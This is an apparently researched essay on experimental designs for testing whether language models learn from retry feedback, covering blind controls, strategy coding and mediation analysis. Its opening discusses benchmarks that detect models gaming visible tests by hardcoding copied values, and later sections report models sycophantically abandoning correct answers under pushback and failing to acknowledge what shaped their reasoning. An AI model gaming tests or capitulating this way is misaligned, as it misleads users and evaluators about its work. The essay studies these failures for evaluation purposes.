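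*SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, and found that this gap grows with task complexity. But its hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, so they may simply be harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) looks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed return values, rather than treating a hidden test failure as proof of cheating. It reports confirmed cases as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If the share were taken over all solutions, a model that never passed anything would appear honest.

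### Critics that have seen the answer

A critic with access to the solution or the grading rubric can give away the answer while seeming only to comment on the attempt. In *Seq@K*, models repaired about twice as many failed criteria when the critic had the rubric as when it didn't.

Some of those criteria would have been hard to infer from the task. In one example, the model plays a strength-training coach for women and receives a request from a user on a men's netball team. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly declined, but failed because the rubric also required it to state explicitly that the user's gender was the reason.

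Telling a critic to keep the answer secret isn't enough. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 222 feedback messages on answers to multiple-choice biology questions and told it not to reveal the correct option. They found that 29 of the messages (13%) hinted at it anyway. Eighteen of these came from two of the six feedback styles, one that gave concrete revision steps and one that covered all the logic needed to reach the answer. The learners were high school students, but a model could use the same hints.

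Furuhashi and colleagues excluded the leaking messages from their analysis. This removed 9 of the 37 messages in each of those two styles and fewer in most of the others, so the styles were no longer compared on quite the same answers. An evaluator with enough data can avoid this mismatch by dropping an item from every style if its message leaks in any of them.

A filter that searches for the final answer, such as the one in *Feedback Friction*, will miss a hint that rules out all the other options. An evaluator can catch such hints by giving a separate model the options and the feedback, but not the question. If the model picks the correct option more often than it does without the feedback, the feedback gives the answer away. For free-form tasks, an evaluator can give the feedback to a much weaker model that normally fails the task. If the weaker model succeeds, the feedback probably contains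 much of the solution.

### Telling the model that a correct answer is wrong

False feedback tests whether a model evaluates the feedback or just follows it. A model that checks its work should change wrong answers more often than right ones when both are challenged in the same way.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, then received one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?", whether or not they were right. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

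All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because most of its first answers were right. The wording of the follow-up also affected accuracy, which fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

The FlipFlop experiment had no control that asked for the answer again without a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026) added one in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a much larger study of eleven recent models. Each test replays a question and an answer, adds a line of pushback, and asks for the answer again. The control omits only the pushback.

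Six of the models also did arithmetic problems in which they had to track two counters and say whether one passed a threshold. Because there are only two possible answers, correctly telling a model that it is wrong gives away the right answer. A high recovery rate on wrong answers would therefore mean little without a comparison with right answers.

In the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, when the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion. Under the same condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Sonnet showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges and opinions. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing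 any calculation.

Sonnet's result is good evidence that a message with no diagnostic content can prompt a model to find its own error. Finding it may not have taken much diagnosis, though. Sonnet was running without extended reasoning, so the message may just have led it to do a calculation it had skipped the first time. An arm that asks the model to show its working on the first attempt would test this.

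Models are not usually selective about which answers they change. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), small Qwen and Llama models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above about 25%. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that the accuracy of seven frontier models didn't predict how often they abandoned correct answers when given counterarguments. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found that a model that is willing to change its answers doesn't necessarily change the ones that are wrong.

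The same problem occurs with code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models received correct and incorrect C++ programs and tried to fix bugs in both. The share of correct programs they broke was at least as large as the share of incorrect programs they fixed.

A model that follows false feedback may be acting reasonably. Test reports are usually accurate, so a model that can't run its code may have good reason to trust them over its own judgement. Giving a model false feedback shows how much it relies on feedback, but whether that reliance is sensible depends on how often feedback is accurate.

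### Swapping in the wrong message

An evaluator can also tell the model truthfully that its code failed but give a false reason. If `second_largest` fails on duplicates but the evaluator attributes the failure to empty lists, a model that uses the feedback should add a check for empty lists. The retry will probably fail, but the edit shows whether the model used the feedback, as in the word-count experiment.

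A simpler version gives the model an error message from another task. When Li and Li did this with Lean proofs, the correct message clearly helped only if the failed proof was also in the context.

A subtler mismatch changes only the detail under study. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) used this approach with models that write software tests, scoring them by how many planted faults their tests caught. The real feedback included which test input had caught which fault. The placebo still gave a general indication of progress but shuffled which inputs were paired with which faults.

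Compared with no feedback, real feedback lowered Qwen2.5's score by about 6.1 points and raised Qwen3.5's by about 2.7. The placebo had almost the same effects, a fall of 6.2 points and a rise of 3.2. The exact pairings therefore made no detectable difference on this measure, and both effects came from something the two messages shared. So the results don't show that only Qwen3.5 could use the feedback. They also don't show that the feedback was useless, because what the messages shared could include the real information about progress.

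### Which information is fair to use

Disqualifying every informative message would be a mistake, because using one well is also a skill. For example, the message that `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` should return 3 doesn't identify duplicates as the problem. To write a program that works on other lists, the model has to work out what this failure has in common with others.

What the feedback can include depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a retry loop works in practice, the feedback can include anything available in deployment, such as error traces and the user's own tests, as long as separate hidden tests determine the score. A claim that the model found its own mistake also requires that the feedback not identify the mistake.

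Some feedback messages supply a requirement that should have been in the original prompt. In one task that *Seq@K* excludes from its main coding results, the tests call a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the prompt never mentions that name. Sonnet 4.6 failed, got the name from the feedback, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed. Hidden tests wouldn't expose this problem, because its logic was already correct. Evaluators can instead put the missing information in the first prompt and measure how much feedback still adds.

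In Liang and colleagues' data, showing the models all the visible tests before their first attempt raised success on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. Feedback after a failed attempt raised it by an average of about 18 points across the same combinations. Much of the benefit of feedback on these tasks may therefore have come from learning the requirements, which the models could have done without failing first.

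On two of the three benchmarks, the models also received feedback if they failed after seeing all the visible tests. This happened with 47 programs, 18 of which later passed the hidden tests. The feedback revealed no new tests, so a leaked requirement can't explain these repairs, although having another attempt could account for some of them.

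## Comparing the reasoning in the failed and the successful attempt

Once an evaluator has ruled out a leaked answer, the natural next step is to compare the two reasoning traces. They will nearly always differ, since sampling at a temperature well above zero produces different traces for the same task even without feedback. A difference between a failed trace and a successful one therefore needs a baseline, just as a recovery rate does.

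### How ContraPrompt learns from pairs of traces

ContraPrompt, a method by Rishav and colleagues, writes rules by comparing the reasoning in weaker and stronger attempts at the same question. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempts each training example up to three times at temperature 1.0. The feedback is little more than a verdict if an answer scores below 0.3, but it includes the type of error if the answer is better and still inadequate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the traces of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts and writes a rule that states when to use a strategy and why. A decision tree later selects the rules that fit each new question.

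In one pair of traces from HotPotQA, the failed trace combined facts from several paragraphs directly, while the successful one first stated which paragraph each fact came from. The resulting rule is for the model to state each fact's source paragraph before combining the facts.

Besides the 24% on GPQA Diamond, Haiku recovered from about 37% of its first-attempt failures on HotPotQA, 25% on GDPR-Bench (finding privacy-law violations in Android code) and 20% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Rishav and colleagues infer from this that the model can often produce the right reasoning but doesn't do so reliably. That is plausible, but resampling without feedback can produce recovery rates in the same range.

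Also, not every pair is necessarily a failure followed by a success. The method keeps any pair whose scores differ by at least 0.02, so on a benchmark with graded scores, both answers can be bad. And because it takes the best and worst attempts regardless of order, the better trace can come from the first attempt, before any feedback.

Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in a retry's context confounds the comparison, so they prompt Sonnet to focus on changes in the reasoning approach rather than in the context. This instruction may keep references to the feedback out of the rules, but it doesn't show how the model would have reasoned without the feedback. Sonnet's input also includes the feedback next to the traces, which makes it easy to interpret any change as a response to the feedback.

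They propose a better test, which they did not run. It would compare the change in reasoning after feedback with the change after a retry without feedback at temperature 1.0. This comparison matters because they chose that temperature to make each retry draw on a wide range of strategies, so the reasoning could change even without feedback.

### What the 16% ablation supports

In an ablation, removing the retries and the paired traces lowered ContraPrompt's scores by an average of 16% relative to the full system. Rishav and colleagues conclude that the contrast between traces is the critical component. But this ablation also removes every successful trace, leaving the rule-writer with only failures. Successful traces alone might have prevented the drop, as might pairs of attempts sampled without feedback.

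In another variant, the rule-writer received only the final answers from each pair. The loss was again 16%, which is better evidence that the text of the traces helped it write useful rules. This still doesn't show why the retries succeeded, because a trace can contain good advice that played no part in the retry's success.

HotPotQA accounts for nearly half of the average loss. The score there fell by 13.8 points, or 29% of the full system's score, so the average loss on the other three benchmarks must have been about 12%. HotPotQA is also sensitive to formatting, because its score measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The answer is Paris", one word in four matches. The precision is 0.25 and the recall is 1, so the score is

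$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.25\times1}{0.25+1}=0.4.$$

The threshold for success is 0.6, so a retry can turn this failure into a success by dropping three words, without changing the reasoning. Three of the four rules in a published excerpt from the HotPotQA tree are about the form of the answer.

Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that some rules only fix formatting, and they keep these as legitimate corrections. That makes sense for improving a prompt, but a test of reasoning has to count recoveries due to formatting fixes separately. But formatting probably doesn't explain everything. A rule-writer can spot a formatting error from the final answers alone, yet the variant with only final answers did no better than the one without pairs. Either the traces contributed more than formatting rules, or the system had already learned those rules from examples on which every attempt failed.

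### Randomising the retries

The missing experiment can be developed into a full design:

1. Run the model once on every task and fix the list of failures before any retries.
2. Assign each failure at random to feedback or blind resampling, with the same temperature and number of retries. If the budget allows, give every failure several retries in both arms instead.
3. Keep the traces of all retries, including the unsuccessful ones.
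4. Remove the feedback and the verdicts, shuffle the traces from the two arms, and give them to raters who don't know which arm each came from.
5. Code the strategy of every attempt with a scheme written in advance.
6. For each arm, count how often each combination of strategy change and success occurs.

A retry's trace may mention the failing test, which would reveal its arm even with the feedback message deleted. Replacing the traces with short summaries can help. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, had a model describe the core idea of each solution in one or two sentences, with instructions to ignore arithmetic and style and not to judge whether the answer was right. The study then grouped the shuffled summaries for each problem by strategy. For a retry experiment, the instructions should also tell the model to leave out any reference to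 an earlier attempt. Evaluators can check the blinding by asking raters to guess which arm each summary came from. If the raters do better than chance, the summaries still reveal the arm.

### Deciding what counts as a new strategy

Whether a retry counts as using a new strategy depends on how finely the scheme divides solutions. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes a coarse standard, under which two solutions match if they share the same overall logic, from a fine one, under which they must match almost step by step. `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` use the same strategy by the coarse standard but not by the fine one. Either standard is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the results can make feedback appear to change the strategy or leave it unchanged.

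A list of strategies for each task makes the coding more consistent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has such lists for 80 maths problems, based on reference solutions with other valid strategies added. A retry study also needs a category for strategies that can't work, because a failed attempt may have used one.

Rating the similarity of two traces is simpler, but the result depends on a cutoff. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) used a model to compare traces from several fine-tuned models with traces from DeepSeek-R1 on a six-point scale. The model rated about half of the pairs "almost identical" and the rest "mostly similar". The share of pairs with different strategies is therefore about half if only "almost identical" counts as the same strategy, and zero if "mostly similar" also counts.

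The scheme also needs a rule for traces that contain several approaches. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) found that when a model solves a problem repeatedly within one trace, the later solutions often reuse earlier strategies. Coding only the final approach is simpler, but it can exaggerate the change between attempts. Suppose the first attempt at `second_largest` tries a single pass, then switches to sorting. If the retry uses a single pass, the scheme would count it as a new strategy even though the model had already considered it. Recording every approach in each trace avoids this.

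Coders will mislabel some traces, and these errors can also look like changes of strategy. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grouped the same summaries and agreed well but not perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.72 (1 means identical groupings and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If coders mislabel 10% of traces at random, two traces with the same strategy can get different labels up to 19% of the time.

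Even with perfect coding, strategies often change by chance. For a given task, let $a_s$ be the share of failed first attempts that use strategy $s$ and $q_s$ its share among blind retries. The probability that a blind retry uses a different strategy from the failed attempt is

$$1-\sum_s a_sq_s.$$

If three strategies have shares of 60%, 30% and 10% among both failed and successful attempts, the strategy changes between attempts 54% of the time even without feedback. An evaluator who looks only at retries with feedback could easily mistake these changes for learning.

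### Why successful retries are not enough

Suppose an experiment has 100 failures in each arm. Blind retries produce 12 recoveries with a new strategy and 11 with the old one, while retries with feedback produce 20 with a new strategy and 15 with the old one. The new strategy then accounts for 52% of the successful blind retries (12 of 23) and 57% of the successful retries with feedback (20 of 35). Someone who reads only the successful retries with feedback would miss that the shares are close, and might conclude that feedback works by changing the strategy.

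Comparing those two percentages doesn't solve the problem, because feedback affects which retries succeed and therefore which ones get compared. If feedback had produced 12 recoveries with a new strategy and 23 with the old one, the new-strategy share would have fallen to 34%, even though recoveries with a new strategy would have been as common as in the blind arm.

Counting recoveries per 100 failures is better. In the example, feedback adds 12 recoveries, 8 with a new strategy and 4 with the old one. With only 100 failures per arm, the 95% interval for the 8-recovery increase is about −2 to +18. Narrowing the interval to ±4 per 100 failures would take about 640 failures per arm.

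Even a precise count wouldn't prove that the new strategies caused the added successes, because the answer also depends on the unsuccessful retries. The table gives two possible versions of the blind arm, with identical recoveries but different numbers of failures under each strategy.

| Retry outcome | Blind, strategy changes in 50 | Blind, strategy changes in 30 | Feedback, strategy changes in 50 |
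|---|---|---|---|
| New strategy, passes | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| New strategy, fails | 38 | 18 | 30 |
| Old strategy, passes | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Old strategy, fails | 39 | 59 | 35 |

If the model changes strategy in 50 of the blind retries, feedback has raised the success rate of new strategies from 24% to 40%, and that of old ones from 22% to 30%, without making new strategies more common. Perhaps a message about duplicates makes the model more careful whichever method it uses. If the model changes strategy in only 30 of the blind retries, new strategies succeed 40% of the time with or without feedback, and part of the gain may come from their being more common with feedback.

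The counts are also net changes. With feedback, the model may use a new strategy to solve some tasks that it would have solved with the old one on a blind retry, so the 8 added recoveries don't correspond to 8 specific tasks that the model solved because it changed strategy.

### Changing the strategy deliberately

A direct test is to assign the model a strategy instead of only observing which one it uses. In one condition, the model gets the original task and a description of the new strategy, but no failed attempt or feedback. In another, it gets the feedback and an instruction to keep its old strategy. The other two conditions pair the new strategy with feedback and the old strategy with no feedback. The pass rates below are invented to show two clear patterns.

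| Condition | If the strategy carries the gain | If the strategy is incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Old strategy, no feedback | 20% | 20% |
| Old strategy, with feedback | 22% | 40% |
| New strategy, no feedback | 40% | 20% |
| New strategy, with feedback | 42% | 40% |

The strategy description must not include the diagnosis. For example, "Go through the list once, tracking the two largest values" describes only a method, while "Go through the list once and skip repeated values" also reveals the bug. The new strategies should come from all the retries with feedback, since taking them only from successful ones would select methods already known to work. A further condition could assign a different plausible strategy, to test whether being given a strategy helps regardless of which one it is.

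Models won't always follow the assigned strategy, so raters should record which strategy each attempt used. The main comparison should still group every attempt by its assigned strategy. Dropping attempts in which the model didn't follow its assignment would bring back the selection problem, because a model may abandon a strategy because it isn't working.

### What causal mediation analysis assumes

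Causal mediation analysis is the standard method for estimating the strategy's contribution from the randomised comparison alone. It divides the effect of a treatment into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which doesn't. Here the treatment is feedback and the mediator is whether the strategy changed.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out the definitions. Let $t$ be 1 with feedback and 0 without, and let $M(t)$ be the mediator's value under treatment $t$. If $Y(t,m)$ is the outcome under treatment $t$ with the mediator set to $m$, the average indirect and direct effects are

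$$\delta(t)=E[Y(t,M(1))-Y(t,M(0))],\qquad \zeta(t)=E[Y(1,M(t))-Y(0,M(t))].$$

The total effect equals $\delta(t)+\zeta(1-t)$. One of the quantities needed is $Y(1,M(0))$, the result of a retry that receives feedback but uses the strategy it would have used without it. No ordinary retry reveals this, so the estimate depends on assumptions:

- Nothing that affects the strategy or the outcome also affects which arm a failure goes to. Randomisation takes care of this.
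- Within each arm, among tasks that are alike on everything measured before the retry, nothing else affects both the strategy and the outcome.
- For every kind of task, the model sometimes changes strategy and sometimes doesn't, in both arms.
- A strategy has the same effect whether the model chose it or the experimenter assigned it.

If these hold, and ignoring differences between tasks for simplicity, the indirect effect is

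$$\delta(t)=\sum_m P(Y=1\mid t,m)\,\bigl[P(m\mid 1)-P(m\mid 0)\bigr].$$

If blind retries change strategy 50 times in 100, as often as retries with feedback, the indirect effect is zero. If they change strategy 30 times in 100, feedback raises the share of new strategies by 20 points. The indirect effect is then $0.20\times(0.400-0.157)$, or 4.9 points, using the blind arm's pass rates, and $0.20\times(0.40-0.30)$, or 2 points, using the feedback arm's. Under both estimates, the change of strategy accounts for fewer than 8 of the 12 added recoveries.

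The second assumption is usually the weak one. In an experiment that Imai and colleagues use as an example, researchers randomised which news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally people watched. They did not randomise the attitudes through which the report was supposed to affect tolerance for the Klan, and political ideology could have influenced both those attitudes and people's tolerance.

In a retry, the hidden factor might be whether the model noticed the bug. In the feedback arm, attempts with a new strategy pass 40% of the time and those with the old one pass 30%. Suppose that, whatever the strategy, attempts in which the model notices the bug pass 60% of the time and the others pass 20%. If the model notices the bug in half of the new-strategy attempts and a quarter of the old-strategy ones, the pass rates are 40% and 30% even though the strategy has no effect.

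Recording whether the model found the bug wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the feedback makes finding it more likely. Imai and colleagues point out that adjusting for a factor that the treatment affects doesn't identify the direct and indirect effects without further assumptions. An evaluator can instead run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the estimate. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) provides methods for randomised trials, where a hidden influence on both mediator and outcome is often the main threat.

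### Moving a trace into another context

With a language model, unlike a person, an experimenter can copy the reasoning from one attempt into the context of another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They added a hint pointing to an answer the model hadn't chosen, then studied cases where the hint changed the model's answer but the reasoning trace never mentioned the hint.

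The same approach could work for feedback. Let $A(c,r)$ be the pass rate with context $c$ and reasoning trace $r$, where $c_0$ and $r_0$ come from a blind retry and $c_1$ and $r_1$ from a retry with feedback. Then

$$\text{direct}=A(c_1,r_0)-A(c_0,r_0),\qquad \text{indirect}=A(c_0,r_1)-A(c_0,r_0).$$

Suppose the pass rate is 20% with neither the feedback nor its trace, 25% with only the feedback, 30% with only the trace, and 45% with both. The direct effect is 5 points and the indirect effect is 10, but the total effect is 25. The other 10 points appear only when the feedback and the trace are both present, so reporting only the direct and indirect effects would be misleading.

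Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint attributed to a Stanford professor had a clear indirect effect for all three of their smaller models on all three question sets, so the traces influenced the answers even though they didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata that stated the answer outright. Feedback that nearly reveals the answer may likewise reduce the written reasoning's influence on the answer, though their experiments didn't include retries.

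Copying a whole trace between retries also copies the solution if the trace already contains the final program, and the indirect effect will then be large whatever role the strategy played. A trace can also quote the feedback. Cutting the trace off after the plan and removing any quoted feedback reduces both problems, but it gives the model text it might never have written. The experiment also requires access to the raw trace, not just a summary.

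### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Text in a reasoning trace can strongly affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the trace was left alone, the expected item, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99% of lists. When they inserted a sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave that item out, it appeared in 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason.

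They then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was extreme (hatred of humans), the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of replies and otherwise gave unrelated explanations. With milder reasons, the range was 14% to 71%. Asking a model why its retry succeeded is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment. But the effect on the lists may not carry over to problem-solving, because the list questions had no single right answer and the inserted text was practically an instruction.

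In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning traces that had led to a correct answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. When the inserted mistakes were all numerical, the rate was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task.

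So the written steps constrained the answer much more when the task was hard for the model. First-attempt failures tend to come from such tasks, so the reasoning on a retry may matter more than on an average task. But Jia and Mu started only from correct attempts. Their reasoning-trained model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, also followed the mistakes much less often, in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases.

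Their study also shows how much results can depend on the way traces are coded. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as silently ignoring the mistake went from 4% to 89% when the classifying model's instructions were changed. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer didn't depend on those instructions. But in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human raters found a wrong-answer share of 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, partly because the scorer had rejected some correct answers.

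Neither experiment separates the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation that comes with writing more. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, and the same amount of extra computation without that step's content should not have the same effect. The answer also should not be settled before the step appears. A retry experiment can test whether extra computation alone produces the effect by giving the blind arm as many reasoning tokens as the feedback arm.

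### Do changes of approach help?

Models sometimes change direction within a single attempt, with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for these shifts in over a million traces, mostly from small models they were training, and found them in 6.3%. Their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.6% of attempts with a shift and 16.4% of those without one.

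That gap makes the shifts look worse than they were, because about 83% of them came from Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On cryptic crosswords, attempts with a shift were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), although the advantage wasn't statistically clear after adjusting for the clue and the temperature. On mathematics, they were less accurate (14.4% against 32.7%). This difference shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 when comparing attempts at the same problem and adjusting for temperature. The remaining difference doesn't prove that shifts do harm, since a model may be more likely to change direction when an attempt is already going badly.

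d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration deliberately, by asking again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Two independent draws would produce about equal numbers of each, so the second pass did improve the answers on average.

The second pass with the instruction corrected about 23% of the wrong answers but also made about 23% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 51%. The experiment had no second pass of equal length without the instruction, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

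Newer models also sometimes find a better interpretation and then don't use it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) traced how eleven models solved 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of text stand for a word or phrase. When a significant rethink led to a better combination of answer and evidence, the models failed to adopt it in 7.7% (GPT-5.5) to 60.2% (Doubao 2.1 Pro) of cases. A rater who looks only for the right idea somewhere in a trace would miss this failure.

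Guo and colleagues also tested whether earlier reasoning holds a model back. They stopped two Qwen models at a point where the trace contained a conflict and a wrong candidate answer, then had them continue with or without the earlier reasoning. Both versions kept the puzzle and a standard summary of the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong candidate | Reached the right answer |
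|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, 60 cases | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, 60 cases | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, 44 cases | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, 44 cases | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much more likely to abandon a wrong candidate answer, but it added only five right answers for one model and two for the other. Most of the extra changes led to another wrong answer. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors when the candidate answer was right. Changing an answer is much easier than correcting it, which is another reason not to treat a change of approach as evidence of better reasoning.

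### Do models repeat the same kind of error?

Classifying the errors instead of the strategies shows whether a retry avoids the fault that caused the failure. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. The models were not allowed to copy existing items from the test. When a question failed, the model wrote an analysis of the failure and tried again with the resulting advice, given as keywords, instructions or an explanation, depending on the condition. In a fourth condition, the model simply had to replace the failed question.

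The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Among the retries that failed, 85.4% had the same category of fault as before, compared with 74.7% expected by chance given how common each category was. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another try rather than from correcting the original error.

The 85.4% describes only failed retries, so it leaves out every error that the models fixed. The figures below cover all 197 initial failures. The numbers of fixed questions were calculated by subtraction, assuming the study categorised every failed retry.

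| Second attempt | Valid question | Same category of fault | Different category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 54 | 127 | 16 |
| Keywords | 51 | 122 | 24 |
| Instructions | 47 | 127 | 23 |
| Explanation | 69 | 108 | 20 |

Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain retry. With explanations, the models fixed 15 more questions than with a plain retry and repeated the same fault 19 fewer times, as we would expect if reflection were useful. But when each model was considered separately, the advantage wasn't statistically clear for six of the eight. The overall conclusion is therefore fair for keywords and instructions but less certain for explanations.

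The comparison with chance is weaker evidence. It pools errors from different models, and if each model has its own usual mistake, even a blind retry would repeat that mistake more often than the pooled errors predict. A blind arm would show how often each model repeats its usual mistake when it isn't told that it made one. The categories are also uncertain, since two human raters agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

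## Checking whether the improvement remains when the feedback is gone

If an error message leads a model to a better method, some of the benefit should carry over to later tasks without error messages. For example, after a successful retry on `second_largest`, an evaluator can ask for the third-largest distinct value and count how often the model's first attempt handles repeated values.

What the result means depends on what the model keeps from the retry.

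| What the model keeps | What a gain on new tasks shows | Control without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Something in the earlier exchange helps with related tasks | A conversation containing only the successful program |
| A rule extracted from the retry | The rule helps a model that reads it | A rule extracted from attempts made without feedback |
| Weights trained on successful retries | The model does better with nothing added to the prompt | Weights trained on ordinary successes |

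The first two tests still rely on added text. Only training can make it unnecessary.

### A new task in the same conversation

Continuing the conversation with a similar task is the easiest test, but the result is hard to interpret because the conversation already contains a working program. The model may adapt that program without learning anything from the error. The conversation also contains the failed program, which can make new answers resemble it. Gumaan concludes in *Feedback That Backfires* that the context has to change after a failure, but not by having the failed action added to it. A model could therefore benefit from the error message and still show no gain, because the failed program offsets the benefit.

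To separate these influences, an evaluator can give the model the new task after different versions of the conversation. One version contains the failed program, the error report and the successful program, a second replaces the report with a placebo, and a third keeps only the successful program. If the successful program alone produces the same gain, the model needed only a worked example. Including an unrelated task, such as parsing a date, also helps. A gain there would suggest that the conversation had made the model more careful in general or had shown it the expected format.

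### A new task with only a rule in the prompt

Replacing the conversation with a short rule, such as "check whether repeated values count separately", prevents the model from copying either program, so a gain shows that the rule contains something useful. The rule may still be wrong about why the retry succeeded.

The new tasks must differ from those that produced the rule. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to write system prompts for future tasks, but the training reward is the average score another model gets when it repeats the previous batch of tasks with the new prompt. A prompt that stored the answers to those tasks could earn a high reward, so only later tasks can show transfer.

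Rishav and colleagues tested their extracted rules on held-out questions from four benchmarks. They compared ContraPrompt with a plain prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and with GEPA, a method that improves prompts by diagnosing one attempt at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions in every condition.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Plain prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
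| HotPotQA | 200 | 25.0 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 540 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 98 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| GDPR-Bench | 687 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |

The rules clearly transferred to new questions in the same benchmarks, but it is less clear what they improved. On BIG-Bench Hard, GEPA achieved nearly all of the 62-point gain without comparing failed and successful attempts, and ContraPrompt added only four more correct answers. The jump from 26% to 88% probably means the plain prompt produced many correct answers in a form that the exact-match scorer rejected. Formatting rules probably account for some of the HotPotQA gain too.

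Formatting is a less likely explanation on GPQA Diamond, where the model only has to choose an option. ContraPrompt got 73 questions right, GEPA 66 and the plain prompt 62. The seven-question lead over GEPA could easily be luck. For example, if ContraPrompt alone solved 15 questions and GEPA alone solved 8, a two-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.21.

Useful rules also came from failures alone. ContraPrompt scored about 34.3 on HotPotQA, 9 points above the plain prompt, when it used only those rules, without retries or paired traces.

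The scores also can't show that feedback was necessary, because no condition used rules drawn from pairs of attempts made without feedback. If such rules worked equally well on the test questions, the improvement would come from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, regardless of why the second attempt succeeded.

The rules for Haiku may also contain knowledge from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model that wrote them. A further experiment avoids this problem by having DeepSeek-V3.1 both write the rules and answer the questions. The task was to label numbers in company filings with one of 139 tags. Accuracy on 441 test examples was 67.2% with the original prompt, 73.0% with GEPA and 74.9% with ContraPrompt. One rule distinguishes the amount a company has borrowed on a credit line from the maximum it could borrow. This is useful information about how the benchmark assigns labels,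 but a developer could have put it in the original prompt.

A rule that doesn't help is also hard to interpret. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a method that gives a model separate instructions for each training task, on the grounds that generic guidance is too weak to change the model's behaviour on hard tasks. If that is right, a rule may fail because it is too general, even if the original message was useful.

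### A new task after training

After training, an evaluator can give the model new tasks with no conversation, rule or feedback in the prompt. If the model scores higher than it did before training, the improvement is in the weights, but it may not have come from the feedback. Training on correct answers can raise a model's score whether or not the model failed first.

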